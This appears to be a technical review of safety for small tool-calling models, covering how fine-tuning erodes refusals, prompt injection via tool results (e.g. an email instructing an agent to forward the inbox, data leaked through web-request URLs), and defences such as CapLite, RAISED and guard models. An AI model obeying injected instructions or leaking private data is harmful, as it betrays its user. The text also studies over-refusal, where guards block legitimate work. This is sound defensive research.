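The training worked in three models, which still made 94.9% to 99.0% of the harmless calls. One of the three has 12 billion parameters, so the training worked in only two of the six models below 10 billion. Each model was trained once, with the same settings. Other settings might have avoided damaging Granite or Qwen, and a second run might have damaged Llama. It is perhaps more surprising that the training carried over to tool calls at all, since it used only 160 examples and none of them showed one.

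### Fine-tuning on harmless tasks

Developers usually train small models to make calls rather than decline them. In *Unintended Misalignment from Agentic Fine-Tuning* (August 2025), Hahm, Min and colleagues examined how this training affects refusals. They trained three small models on examples of harmless web tasks and tested them before and after training on 165 ordinary web tasks and 63 harmful ones.

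| Model | Ordinary tasks completed | Harmful tasks completed | Harmful tasks refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2.4% → 22.4% | 23.8% → 61.9% | 31.7% → 7.9% |
| GLM-4-9B | 5.5% → 17.0% | 27.0% → 54.0% | 3.2% → 4.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 3.0% → 7.3% | 14.3% → 57.1% | 3.2% → 12.7% |

Llama's success rate rose by 20 percentage points on ordinary tasks and 38 points on harmful ones, while its refusal rate fell by 24 points. It completed 24 more of the 63 harmful tasks, with 15 fewer refusals and 9 fewer failed attempts, so it became both more willing to attempt these tasks and better at completing them. The other two models rarely refused to begin with, and their refusals rose slightly, so their extra harmful completions came from greater skill.

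The same group's tests on writing and running code show the loss of refusals more clearly. After training on code tasks, Llama completed the same share of ordinary tasks as before (71.8%), but its success rate on harmful tasks rose from 43.4% to 66.1% and its refusal rate fell from 15.2% to 2.6%. All three models refused less often in these tests after training.

Hahm and colleagues trace the effect to the first few words of the answer. Before training, every refusal Llama gave on the harmful web tasks began with "I cannot". The training examples all begin with a step of the task, so the trained model is much more likely to start its answer with such a step. Once it has begun a task, it usually continues.

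This matters more for small models than for large ones, because developers usually train a small model before using it for tool calls. If the training examples come from an agent's own logged calls, as Belcak and colleagues recommend, most of them will be requests that a model carried out, unless somebody adds refusals. A benchmark of tool-call accuracy would not measure the resulting loss in the model's ability to refuse. The smallest model in the refusal tests described here is Llama-3.2-3B, which is larger than FunctionGemma, so the size of that loss is unknown for models that run on a phone in under a second.

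### Two remedies and their cost

If the first words of an answer determine whether a model refuses, the pipeline can insert those words itself. When Hahm and colleagues started every answer of the trained Llama with "I can't", the model refused all the harmful web tasks, but it also completed only 10.3% of the ordinary ones, down from 22.4%.

The PING method searches for a better opening to put in front of every answer a model gives. A large model proposes five openings per round for 20 rounds, and a program scores each one by adding the success rate on harmless tasks to the refusal rate on harmful ones. Across the models, the best openings raised refusals by an average of 68.3 points on web tasks and 44.6 on code tasks, and lowered success on ordinary tasks by 1.8 points. The model reads the opening rather than generating it, so 20 extra tokens would take about a hundredth of a second at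 FunctionGemma's speed on the Pixel.

PING needs a pipeline that can set the start of the model's answer and lets the model write text before a call. A grammar that allows only calls, as in some of the constrained decoders described earlier, blocks both the opening and the refusal. Placing the opening text at the end of the user's message instead did not help much. On the web tasks, Llama refused in 14.3% of cases with this placement, compared with 79.4% when the text began its answer.

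The other remedy is to put refusals of harmful actions into the training data. *AgentAlign* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) starts from 240 abstract sequences of actions, such as searching the web, downloading a file and running it, that occur in harmful activities. A language model fills each sequence with concrete tools and writes harmful requests that would use them. It also writes harmless requests for the same sequences, including borderline ones such as authorised security testing. The training data pairs the harmful requests with refusals and the harmless ones with completed runs, so the model being trained can't learn to refuse whenever it sees a particular tool.

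Three trained models were tested on AgentHarm, a benchmark of 176 harmful tasks and 176 harmless counterparts. Its scoring rules mostly check whether the model called particular functions with the right arguments, and a language model judges what the rules cannot. In the last two columns, the trained model's prompt also includes an instruction to refuse harmful requests.

| Model | Harmful tasks refused | Harmless tasks refused | Harmful refused, with instruction | Harmless refused, with instruction |
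|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral-8B | 0% → 79.5% | 0% → 2.8% | 88.6% | 18.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 21.6% → 85.8% | 0% → 5.7% | 97.2% | 29.0% |
| Functionary-Small-v3.2 (8B) | 52.8% → 88.6% | 0.6% → 12.5% | 92.0% | 23.9% |

Training alone brought the three models' refusal rates close to those of Claude 3.5 Haiku, which refused 86.4% of the harmful tasks and 15.9% of the harmless ones. Training also raised Qwen's and Functionary's scores on the harmless tasks, but lowered Ministral's from 69.1% to 63.3%. Adding the instruction led to a few more correct refusals and many more needless ones.

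The rarer harmful requests are, the more harmless requests a model refuses for each harmful one it stops. If one request in a thousand is harmful, the trained Qwen model would refuse about 57 harmless requests per thousand and stop 0.64 more harmful ones than the untrained model. That is worthwhile only if a harmful task does at least about 90 times as much damage as a refused harmless one. With the added instruction, needless refusals rise to about 290 per thousand. AgentHarm's harmless tasks resemble its harmful ones, so an ordinary calendar assistant would probably refuse less often. But in an unsupervised pipeline nobody can rephrase a refused request, so each needless refusal results in a missing call.

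Results like Hahm and colleagues' suggest that the order of training also matters. If a developer starts with a model trained on AgentAlign's refusals and then trains it only on task examples, its refusals could weaken again, so it is safer to include refusal examples in the last round of training.

### Harm from ordinary requests

All of these tests involve a harmful request. *Who Tests the Testers?* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, March 2026) looks for harm that existing benchmarks miss, mostly in requests with no bad intent. In one example, the user asks an agent to answer an email about an invoice and use the payment link from the same email. The agent answers the right email but takes the link from a different, forwarded one. The request itself contains nothing to refuse, because the harm comes from a single argument in the agent's call.

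Their audit, SafeAudit, covers AgentHarm and two other benchmarks, with four environments from each, such as email, travel and online shopping. For each environment, a language model turns the benchmark's unsafe cases into short rules about what the agent must or must not do. Chen and colleagues select a small set of rules that prevents all of those cases when they add it to the agent's prompt. They then generate 500 new test cases, by listing possible chains of tool calls and working out where each could go wrong, and run the agent on them with the rules in place:

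```
uncovered rate = new cases still unsafe with all rules applied / all new cases
```

The reported overall rate was more than 20%. Llama-3.1-8B, the only small model in the main test, had rates from 10.2% to 34.6% depending on the environment, averaging 19%. GPT-4o-mini's rates were mostly higher, reaching 78.0%. This doesn't mean Llama is safer in general, because the rules fit some models better than others and a weaker agent may fail to complete a harmful chain of actions.

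The rate probably overstates what the benchmarks lack, because a case can stay unsafe when the agent ignores a rule that covers it as well as when no rule does. The judge that labelled the runs is a 7-billion-parameter model with an accuracy of 91.5%, and Llama's lowest rates are close to the judge's error rate. When GPT-4.1 judged GPT-4o-mini's email cases, the rate fell from 56.4% to 45.8%, which is still far too high to be explained by judging errors. In many of the new cases the agent should ask a question, for example when a search finds two people called Dana, and a model that refuses every harmful request in AgentHarm can still email the wrong one without asking.

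## Attack tests: instructions hidden in tool results

An ordinary request can also lead to a harmful call if a tool result contains a malicious instruction. Suppose the user asks for a summary of the unread emails, and one email from a stranger contains an instruction to forward the whole inbox to an outside address. The pipeline fetches the emails and appends them to the prompt. If the model follows the stranger's instruction, it writes a valid `send_email` call and the pipeline runs it. The model may also write the summary, so the user has no reason to suspect a problem.

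In a prompt injection attack, an attacker places text in data that a model reads so that the model will follow it as an instruction. Web pages, calendar invitations, hotel reviews and the subject line of a bank transfer can carry such text. Training a model to refuse harmful requests from its user doesn't directly address these attacks, because the user hasn't asked for anything harmful.

### Why a model cannot reliably separate data from instructions

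Calendar software displays an event's title but never runs it as a command. A language model, however, receives the system prompt, the user's request and a stranger's email as one sequence of tokens, and all of them affect what it writes next. Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues (2024) write in *AgentDojo* that models have no formal way to distinguish instructions from data.

Pipelines label the parts of a prompt, for instance with a marker that opens a tool result, but to the model these labels are just more tokens. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, measured which source models internally attribute a piece of text to. They found that this attribution depends on the text's style rather than its label, so a model can treat a command in a web page as the user's own words. The degree of confusion, measured before the model wrote any tokens, predicted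 whether an attack would succeed.

Ignoring every instruction in a tool result would not work either, because some are legitimate. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to carry out the to-do list in an email from Alice. Her instructions and an attacker's would both arrive in a tool result. *IPIGuard* (An, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) advises users to avoid such requests, because an injected instruction would look like part of the task.

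### AgentDojo and its three measures

Most of the results below come from AgentDojo, a benchmark that simulates an office suite, a Slack workspace, a bank and a travel agency. The first version had 97 user tasks, which needed up to 18 tool calls each, and 629 security cases. Each case pairs a user task with an attacker's goal, such as a transfer to the attacker's account, and puts the injected text in data that the model has to read for the task. Ordinary code then checks the state of the simulated services, because the injection might also mislead a language model acting as judge.

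```
task success without attack = user tasks completed / user tasks
task success under attack   = attacked runs with the user's task completed / attacked runs
attack success rate         = attacked runs with the attacker's goal achieved / attacked runs
```

As in the refusal tests, an agent can look perfectly safe by never calling a tool, so the other two measures matter.

### Defences written by the agent's own model

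*CapLite* (Xu, Liu and Nakayama, 2026) reports the largest test of small models. It covers 13 open-weight models with 1.7 to 12 billion parameters, plus two larger ones for comparison. Each model faced 929 cases in which the attacker's goal required a tool call, for a total of 13,935 attacked runs per defence. With no defence, 2,322 attacks (16.7%) succeeded.

Xu and colleagues then tried four existing defences. In each, the agent's own model writes something that limits what the agent can do:

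| Defence | What the model writes | How the defence uses it |
|---|---|---|
| Progent | A policy of allowed tools and arguments | Code blocks every call that no rule allows |
| IPIGuard | A graph of the calls the task needs, before it reads any tool result | The agent follows the graph and may add only read calls |
| DRIFT | The expected sequence of calls and a checklist of arguments | A validator looks for deviations |
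| CaMeL | A program that carries out the task | An interpreter runs it and tracks where every value came from |

All four defences were designed mainly for large models. With small models, they performed much worse than the idea behind them suggests. The table also includes CapLite, the researchers' own defence.

| Defence | Task success without attack | Task success under attack | Attack success rate | Models with no successful attack | Tokens per run |
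|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.4% | 50.2% | 16.7% | 0 of 15 | 28,000 |
| Progent | 43.8% | 40.6% | 4.9% | 1 of 15 | 63,400 |
| IPIGuard | 40.1% | 35.7% | 3.1% | 2 of 15 | 60,500 |
| DRIFT | 35.7% | 34.9% | 1.5% | 4 of 15 | 28,100 |
| CaMeL | 24.9% | 27.2% | 0.1% | 12 of 15 | 93,700 |
| CapLite | 28.1% | 29.0% | 0% | 15 of 15 | 17,100 |

A policy, graph or checklist decides what the agent may do, so a mistake in it can let an attack through. Progent's policies let through 676 attacks. They were also often too strict, blocking 25% to 77% of the write calls that agents attempted under attack, depending on the model. On Llama-3.1-8B, 38 attacks succeeded with Progent and 71 with IPIGuard, compared with 33 with no defence. With DRIFT, four models had no successful attacks because they did so little. Each completed fewer than 10% of the tasks.

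CaMeL fails differently. A faulty program written by the model usually doesn't run, so neither the user nor the attacker gets anything. Only 20 attacks succeeded, 17 of them on one model with 2.6 billion parameters. But on eight of the 15 models, more than 15% of runs ended without a working program. For Granite-4.2-8B the figure was 68%, mostly because the model returned no code. CaMeL allows up to ten rounds of repair, which is why it uses so many tokens.

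### Policies that change and reads that leak

Progent did much better in its developers' own test, where it cut the attack success rate on AgentDojo from 39.9% to 1.0%. The choice of models probably explains part of the gap, and the way the policy changes during a task may explain another part. After each tool result, the model can propose a new policy, and a program checks whether it would allow any call that the old one blocked. If so, the new policy needs approval. Otherwise, it takes effect at once. In Shi and colleagues' test, only 6% of updates needed approval.

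The approver can be a person or a setting that automatically accepts or rejects every wider policy. An unsupervised pipeline can use only the automatic settings. Rejecting everything would stop the agent from carrying out Alice's to-do list, and accepting everything would mean trusting the model that has just read the stranger's email. Xu and colleagues describe a policy update after every successful call but mention no approval step, so they may have tested a weaker form of Progent. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) is more sceptical of the approach in general, judging that Progent still depends on the model to filter malicious instructions out of tool results.

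An and colleagues, who developed IPIGuard, identified a gap in it. If the user asks the agent to pay a bill and the attacker also wants a payment, the graph already contains the payment call, so the attacker only has to change the account number. To counter this, the developers prompt the model to make a separate call for any instruction it finds in the data. The pipeline returns a simulated result without running that call, and the model then fills in the real payment as if it had already dealt with the instruction.

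They also let the agent add read calls during the task, on the grounds that these change nothing. This is unsafe when a read call can reach the internet, because the web address it requests can carry private data to whoever runs the server. When Xu and colleagues tested this kind of attack on eight models, it succeeded in 85 of 168 runs with no defence, 69 of 168 with IPIGuard, and none with CaMeL or CapLite.

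### CapLite: fixing the write calls before reading

CapLite takes the security decisions away from the model. Code sorts the tools into read and write tools by looking for verbs such as "get" and "send" in their names and descriptions. It also sorts their arguments. The ones that decide whom or what a call affects get the strictest check: recipients, accounts, amounts, object identifiers and web addresses. A request then goes through these steps:

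1. The model sees only the user's request and the tool descriptions, and plans up to ten calls, with placeholders for values it has to look up. From here on, nothing can add, replace or reorder a write call.
2. The model makes up to ten read calls and reads the results, including any injected text.
3. For each placeholder, code extracts possible values from the results and the model picks one. The model also writes free text, such as the body of an email.
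4. Before each write call runs, code checks that every strict argument exactly matches something in the user's request. If a value is missing from the request, CapLite asks the user to confirm it.

For the request to summarise unread emails, a correct plan contains no write calls. The stranger's text can still mislead the model in step 2, but the pipeline has no `send_email` call to run. If the user asks for a payment of 100 euros, injected text can't change the amount to 1, because the check requires the whole number, not just one of its digits.

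No attack succeeded in the 13,935 runs, or in 7,432 further runs with a version of the attack that used knowledge of the tools. This is expected, since the two rules exclude such calls whatever the model outputs, so the test mainly confirms that the code enforces the rules. Both rules are necessary. On eight models, removing the check in step 4 let 106 of 7,432 attacks through, and allowing the model to add write calls after reading let 53 through.

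### The price, and what the guarantee leaves out

With CapLite, average success on unattacked tasks fell from 59.4% to 28.1%. The most capable small models lost the most, so a developer who adds CapLite to one of them can expect a larger drop than the average. Qwen3.5-4B fell from 90.7% to 36.1% and Qwen3.5-9B from 93.8% to 27.8%, while the much weaker Qwen3-1.7B fell from 17.5% to 11.3%.

Planning before reading is the main difficulty. In 43% of the failures, the model had planned the wrong write calls or left some out, usually by planning none. In another 38%, nothing stopped the run but the result was wrong. Tool errors caused 11%, and unanswered confirmation requests caused 8%.

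The request about Dana's meeting would fall into the last group because it contains neither `ev_481` nor `c_17`, which both come from the calendar. CapLite would stop and ask the user before moving the meeting. A user who is there can answer with one click, but otherwise the task ends. CapLite would interrupt fewer tasks in a pipeline whose requests already contain exact addresses, amounts and account numbers.

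The guarantee doesn't cover the text of a message. CapLite could send an email to the address the user gave, with a body that a stranger had dictated or that quoted a private document. Injected text can also change dates and times, influence which read calls the model makes, and alter the final answer. Xu and colleagues left 20 cases per model out of the attack success rate because the attacker only wanted the final answer to include a certain sentence, and they state that CapLite does not defend against this. CapLite also doesn't correct ordinary mistakes, such as choosing the wrong Friday.

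Xu and colleagues, who designed CapLite, ran the comparison themselves and adapted the other defences to their setup. They used one benchmark, ran each configuration once and switched off the models' reasoning, which may have hurt defences that need a program or policy more than it hurt the others. These choices affect the gaps between the defences but not CapLite's result of zero. The code and the outcome of every run are public, so others can check the results.

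Their appendix also has results for simpler defences on eight of the models:

| Defence | Task success without attack | Attack success rate | Tokens per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.2% | 16.9% | 32,500 |
| Marking untrusted text | 43.7% | 16.5% | 30,000 |
| Repeating the user's request | 47.6% | 13.0% | 83,100 |
| Injection detector | 26.7% | 3.0% | 23,000 |
| Tool filter | 32.7% | 3.0% | 11,100 |
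| CapLite | 25.6% | 0% | 16,200 |

The tool filter, which narrows the list of tools to those the request seems to need, stops more than four fifths of the attacks. It also completes more tasks than CapLite with fewer tokens. It may be the better choice for a pipeline that mostly looks things up, but 226 attacks still succeeded in 7,432 runs, which is hard to accept in a pipeline that makes payments.

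### Are smaller models safer?

Within two model families, attacks on undefended agents succeeded more often when the model was larger. The rates in the last column are calculated from the number of successful attacks in 929 runs.

| Model | Task success without attack | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 17.5% | 6.8% |
| Qwen3-4B | 33.0% | 12.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | 47.4% | 19.5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 66.0% | 29.9% |
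| Gemma 4 E2B | 38.1% | 0.6% |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 49.5% | 8.1% |
| Gemma 4 12B | 81.4% | 38.4% |

The smallest model's low attack success rate in the last column may reflect weak tool calling rather than resistance to attack, because the attacker's goal also takes valid calls with the right arguments. Debenedetti and colleagues noticed in 2024 that weak models often fail at the attacker's task even when the injection has worked. The Qwen3 figures fit this explanation well, since the attack success rate is roughly 0.4 times the task success rate at every size.

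A model's inability to carry out an attack doesn't fully explain why attacks fail. Gemma 4 E2B completed more tasks than Qwen3-4B, yet only six attacks on it succeeded, compared with 115 on Qwen3-4B. Qwen3.5-9B was slightly better at its tasks than Qwen3.5-4B, but fewer attacks on it succeeded, 114 compared with 191.

*ToolHazard* (Mou, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on 87 long tasks with six kinds of attack. Averaged over the six, Qwen3-4B passed 38% of the checks for the user's task and 27% of those for the attacker's. DeepSeek-V3.2, a far larger model, passed 82% and 56%. Mou and colleagues attribute Qwen3-4B's lower attack figure to weaker instruction following, which is consistent with the ratio between the two figures being almost the same for both models. Gemini 3.1 Pro came closer to resisting the attacks, with averages of 81% and 30%. On three of the six kinds of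 attack, it did less of the attacker's work than Qwen3-4B, despite being much more capable.

A model that resists attacks because it lacks the skill to carry them out can lose that protection when a developer improves it. Training on successful runs without attacks raised Qwen3-4B's score on the user's tasks from 38% to 67%, and the attack success rate rose from 25% to 30%. The same training also made Qwen3-8B better at its tasks but lowered the attack success rate from 36% to 23%, so improving a model's skill doesn't always make it more vulnerable.

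Other studies also find that a model's size is a poor guide to whether attacks will succeed. *Readable Before Actionable* (2026) found that attack success in the Qwen2.5 family rose to 47.0% at 7 billion parameters, then fell to 42.5% at 14 billion. Llama-3.1-8B had similar accuracy on clean prompts, but an attack success rate of only 27.1%. In *INFUSE* (2026), attacks succeeded in 26.3% of runs against GPT-5 and 8.4% against the smaller GPT-5-Nano. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) reports on a public competition in which 464 participants made over 271,000 attempts against 13 models. Every model was vulnerable to at least some attacks, and the paper concludes that model family and training mattered more than capability.

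*Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (2026) tested injections in web pages and found that they worked on small models in 4.2% of cases, compared with 1.2% for large models and 0.6% for medium-sized and closed ones. Small models flagged the attack in 4.8% of cases, compared with 25.1% for closed models. The injection success rate for small models rose to 8.0% when they received the page as plain text. Mou and colleagues similarly found that attacks worked better in free text than in structured formats such as JSON. Stripping web pages down to plain text to shorten the prompt may therefore make injections more effective.

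### When the attack needs only one call

A small model that fails at long chains can still make a single web request. *Silent Egress* (Lan, Kaul and colleagues, 2026) tested an agent built on Qwen2.5-7B that could make web requests. The user asked for a summary of a web page, and the pipeline automatically added the page's title, description and text to the prompt. In 423 of 480 attack runs (88%), the agent sent private data to the attacker's server. The final answer looked harmless in 95% of the successful attacks, so checking that answer would have missed them. In 120 control runs with harmless pages, the agent sent nothing to the server.

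The setup favoured the attacker because the private data was already in the prompt and the system prompt contained little besides the tool format. The study also tested only one model. The 88% result shows that a model this small isn't protected from simple attacks by being too weak to carry them out, but it isn't an estimate of how often real agents leak data.

Lan and colleagues then tried several defences, with 30 runs each:

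| Defence | Runs in which data left |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| Tags marking web content as untrusted | 100% |
| Warning in the system prompt | 67% |
| Tags and warning together | 57% |
| List of allowed web domains | 0% |

With the list in place, the model still tried to send the data in all 30 runs, and the network rule blocked every attempt. Unlike the warning, the rule works whether or not the model follows it. It can still fail, for example if an attacker takes over a site on the list or an allowed site redirects requests elsewhere. An agent that has to browse the open web can't use a short list.

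### Training a model to disregard injected text

Developers can also train the model itself. Mou and colleagues did this with Qwen3 models, first on successful runs without attacks and then with reinforcement learning in attacked environments, where the score for each run was:

```
reward = success on the user's task − success on the attacker's task
```

A model that does nothing gets zero, so it can't score well by refusing to act. On AgentDojo, which was not part of the training, the attack success rate fell from 14.2% to 7.2% for Qwen3-4B and from 29.2% to 18.3% for Qwen3-8B. Both models also completed more of the user's tasks.

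*RAISED* (Dhouib, Elliker and colleagues, 2026) reports much lower rates for larger models. It also describes a side effect of earlier training methods, which train a model to avoid injected instructions but give it little practice with legitimate ones. In one example, the user had told the agent to finish a password change on its own. When a tool result called for a verification code, the trained model stopped and asked the user for it, although it could have looked the code up.

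RAISED starts with a frozen copy of the model, which invents tool-use tasks, solves them and writes injections for the tool results. Many of the tasks require the model to act on legitimate guidance from a tool. A second copy then learns to predict the same next tokens as the frozen copy, even when its own prompt contains an injection:

```
loss = sum over tokens of KL( frozen copy, clean prompt ‖ trained copy, clean or injected prompt )
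```

KL measures how far one set of probabilities is from another and is zero when they are equal. The trained copy therefore learns to behave as if the injection were absent, while still responding to the legitimate parts of the tool result.

On Gemma 4 12B, this cut the attack success rate on AgentDojo from 39.5% to 1.0%. Task success fell from 84.5% to 83.5% without attack and rose from 64.0% to 80.5% under attack. SecAlign++, an earlier training method, had a similar attack success rate of 1.1%, but its task success without attack was 77.3%. Gemma 4 12B was the smallest of the three models tested, so the results may not carry over to models that run on a phone.

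Xu and colleagues tested the same Gemma model and found almost the same baseline, so the results can be roughly compared. CapLite stopped every attack but cut task success from 81.4% to 41.2%. RAISED kept nearly all of the model's usefulness and let through about 1% of attacks. If each injected email had an independent 1% chance of success, an attacker who sent 100 would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once.

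Dhouib and colleagues also used fixed attacks, written without knowledge of the trained model. An attacker who adapts to the model may succeed more often, whereas CapLite's limits on write calls hold for any injected text. Dhouib and colleagues recommend using RAISED in addition to access controls and restricted tools, not as a replacement for them.

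## Tests of checks placed before execution

Whatever a model has learned or been tricked into, its call does nothing until the pipeline executes it. A check at that point can stop an attack, a forbidden call or a plain mistake, but it adds time to every call that was fine. Pipelines use four kinds of check, and they differ mainly in how much information they have. Suppose the model has looked up the wrong Dana and is about to email her:

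| Check | What it can use | Does it stop the email? | Added wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules | The function, its arguments and stored data | Only if a rule covers that address | Almost none |
| Guard model | Also the request and the earlier calls | Perhaps, if it notices the mismatch | About 0.1 to 1.6 s |
| Delay or rollback | Whatever somebody notices in the meantime | Only if the email is still waiting to go out | As long as the developer chooses |
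| Human approval | What the prompt displays | If the person reads the address | Seconds to hours |

### Fixed rules

*TACT-Bench* (Hashemi Rad, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compares written rules with a language model that does the same job. The test simulates an online shop whose assistant has 33 tools and a written company policy. Another language model plays a customer who wants something the policy forbids, such as a new gift card sent to an outside email address without the required approval. The customer has not seen the policy, but adapts its story to the assistant's replies and keeps trying after a refusal.

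Tool-Guard uses ordinary code written from the policy to check every call that would change something. The code can read the call's arguments, the shop's database and earlier tool results. Policy-Guard instead gives a second language model the policy, the whole conversation and a checklist for the tool being called. Both return a blocked call to the assistant with an explanation and a permitted next step.

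The table averages results across six assistants, with about 150 attacks on each. A failure means the assistant made a forbidden call or did not reach the correct final state, for instance because it also refused a permitted alternative. Refusing a forbidden request counts toward the combined score only to the extent that the assistant also completes similar legitimate requests. The last column is a rough estimate, calculated by dividing the combined score by the refusal rate.

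| Check | Failures under attack | Combined score | Similar legitimate tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.3% | 54.7% | About 93% |
| Tool-Guard (rules) | 30.9% | 63.3% | About 95% |
| Policy-Guard (language model) | 29.9% | 56.8% | About 84% |

The language model prevented slightly more failures than the rules but seems to have disrupted far more legitimate work. The rules disrupted little or no legitimate work and added no model call. But they prevented only about a fifth of the failures, partly because code that checks arguments and records can miss a violation that is visible only in the conversation. For example, if the policy requires a customer to confirm a cancellation first, the arguments of the cancellation call don't show whether the customer did.

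Rules also take manual work, because somebody has to translate the policy into code for each tool that changes something, and revise the code when the policy or the tool changes. Policy-Guard's checklists were also written by hand for each tool. CapLite avoids most of this work by applying two general rules to all write calls, but it completes far fewer tasks.

The rules helped weaker assistants most. Failures fell by about 12 percentage points for GPT-OSS-120B, Mistral-Large-3 and DeepSeek-V3.2, compared with 1.5 points for Claude Opus 4.8. A small model might therefore gain even more, but all six assistants tested were large.

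Rules also added little delay but let some harmful actions through in a test on simulated household robots. In *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) attached six guards in turn to the same GPT-4o agent and gave it disguised harmful instructions. Guards that used only rules added almost no time, fine-tuned classifiers added a modest amount, and guards that consulted a general language model were the slowest. AgentSpec, which applies written rules before each action, never stepped in during 83% of the runs with one type of attack. Under that attack, the harm occurred in 22.6% of runs with AgentSpec, compared with 32.4% without any guard.

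Wang and colleagues point out another weakness of checking one action at a time. By the time the guard blocks an action, the agent has already carried out the earlier ones. For example, if a rule blocks the email to Dana, the agent has already moved the meeting and nobody has told her.

### Guard models and what they catch

In *StepGuard*, Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter guard to judge each proposed call in light of the request and the earlier calls. Their training data include groups of simulated runs that are identical up to a risky step. The agent then takes the unsafe action in one run, refuses in another, and notices the risk and continues safely in a third. Other runs use the same tools for harmless tasks, so the guard can't simply learn to treat any use of a payment tool as dangerous.

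The table compares StepGuard with other guards on 1,220 proposed calls, about 29% of which were unsafe. Zheng and colleagues report accuracy and F1, a score that combines the share of unsafe calls a guard flags with the share of its flags that are correct. The last two columns can be calculated from these two figures and the share of unsafe calls. Llama Guard 3 is a Meta model for moderating conversations. Its time comes from a separate test described below.

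| Guard | Time per check | Unsafe calls caught | Safe calls wrongly blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| StepGuard (4B) | 0.60 s | 99% | 6% |
| TS-Guard (7B) | 0.92 s | 73% | Under 1% |
| ShieldAgent-THU (7B) | 0.90 s | 95% | 47% |
| Llama Guard 3 (8B) | 0.15 s | 16% | 4% |

Llama Guard is four times as fast as StepGuard but misses five out of six unsafe calls. It was built to recognise harmful content, which a transfer to an attacker's account does not contain. On a companion test with openly harmful requests, its accuracy was 82.2%, compared with 73.8% for StepGuard.

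StepGuard's error rates also depend on the test. On a broader mix of cases, it caught 86.4% of the unsafe ones and wrongly flagged 21.6% of the safe ones. On 100 recorded runs checked by hand, the figures were 88% and 24%. A developer who expects the 6% from the table could therefore see several times as many safe calls blocked in a different setting.

Zheng and colleagues also put the guard to work on an agent built on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B:

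| Benchmark | Attack or harm score, no guard | With StepGuard | Tasks completed, no guard | With StepGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | 25.1% | 1.2% | 89.7% | 90.7% |
| AgentDyn | 21.2% | 9.3% | 73.3% | 66.7% |
| AgentHarm | 22.8% | 3.4% | 70.9% | 52.8% |

On AgentDojo, the guard stopped nearly all attacks without measurably reducing task completion. On AgentHarm, whose harmless tasks closely resemble its harmful ones, the agent completed a quarter less legitimate work with the guard in place.

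A small change in a guard's caution can noticeably affect how often the agent completes its tasks. After ordinary reinforcement learning, StepGuard was right on 75.3% of safe cases and 88.3% of unsafe ones. Zheng and colleagues then gave more weight during training to whichever group the guard was getting wrong more often, which raised accuracy on safe cases to 78.4% and lowered it on unsafe ones to 86.4%. The agent's task success on AgentDojo rose from 85.3% to 90.7%, while attack success rose only from 0.9% to 1.2%.

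### Why a fast agent makes the same guard expensive

StepGuard took 0.6 seconds per check and made 4.22 checks per AgentDojo task, for a total of 2.53 seconds. That was 7.24% of the time for the whole task, so a task took about 34.9 seconds, and everything except the guard took 32.4. If the rest ran ten times as fast, the guard's share would be:

```
guard's share = 2.53 / (2.53 + 32.4 / 10) = 2.53 / 5.77 = 44%
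```

The guard now takes almost half the user's wait, although it has not become slower. For the request about Dana's meeting, the small model's share of the wait could fall to about one second if the pipeline read the tool list in advance. Three checks at StepGuard's speed would add 1.8 seconds and nearly triple the wait. Checking only the two write calls would add 1.2 seconds.

These figures assume that the guard would run just as fast on the user's device, which is unlikely. StepGuard generates about 196 tokens per check, which would take 1.4 seconds even at FunctionGemma's decoding speed on the Pixel. StepGuard would probably be slower, because it has about fifteen times as many parameters. A pipeline that runs a tiny model on a phone would probably have to send the call to a server for checking, which would add network time and send out private data that running locally was meant to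 keep on the phone.

*Safety Sentry* (Chen, Hu and Wang, 2026) measured a similar delay with another 4-billion-parameter guard. The agent, which used GPT-5.5, took 3.75 seconds per step, and the guard added 1.57 seconds, or 42%. The guard refused 92.7% of the steps it should have refused and interrupted 5.1% of those it should have let through. The 0.15 seconds for Llama Guard 3 comes from the same test, on the same type of graphics card. Llama Guard writes about three tokens, enough for "safe" or "unsafe", while Safety Sentry writes about 78, including its reason and, if needed, a question for the user.

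Most of a guard's time therefore goes into generating output, so a developer can make it faster by asking for a shorter answer. *Persona Guardrail* (Pal, Maddireddy and colleagues, 2026) describes a guard at Uber that answers with a single token, allow or block. About 93% of its input is the same for every request, so the server processes that part once and stores the result. Under loads of 5 to 50 requests per second, half of the checks took less than about 25 milliseconds, and 90% less than about 61 milliseconds. These times exclude the network and the rest of the application.

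On Pal and colleagues' own benchmark, this guard approved 4.7% of the messages it should have blocked and blocked 3.6% of the legitimate ones. They report rates below 2% and 1%, respectively, in production, but don't give the underlying counts. The guard's accuracy comes largely from a list of what each agent is supposed to do, which developers review and refine. With only a list of forbidden things, it caught just 14.5% of harmless requests outside the agent's job.

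Their comparison of guard models gives a reason not to shrink the guard along with the agent. They chose Qwen3-30B-A3B, which has 30 billion parameters but uses only about 3 billion for each token. It blocked at most 1% of legitimate requests and took 95 milliseconds. Qwen2.5-3B took 81 milliseconds but blocked between 33% and 51%. Qwen3-8B took 170 milliseconds and blocked 7% to 15%.

Persona Guardrail checks the user's message before the agent starts and the agent's answer at the end, but not the tool calls in between. The agent could therefore email the wrong Dana, and its final message, "I have emailed her", would look normal. Pal and colleagues leave checking tool calls to future work, so their times show how fast a one-token guard can be but not how well one would judge a call.

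### Delaying a call or running it reversibly

Speculative execution can also hide the time a check takes. *Sherlock* (Ro, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) uses it for agents that split a task into several steps, with a small model, Llama-3.1-8B, as the main model. A verifier checks a step's output, for example by asking a larger model to criticise it or by comparing several answers. In the paper's measurements, a single verification made a step take up to 28.9 times as long and cost up to 53.2 times as much.

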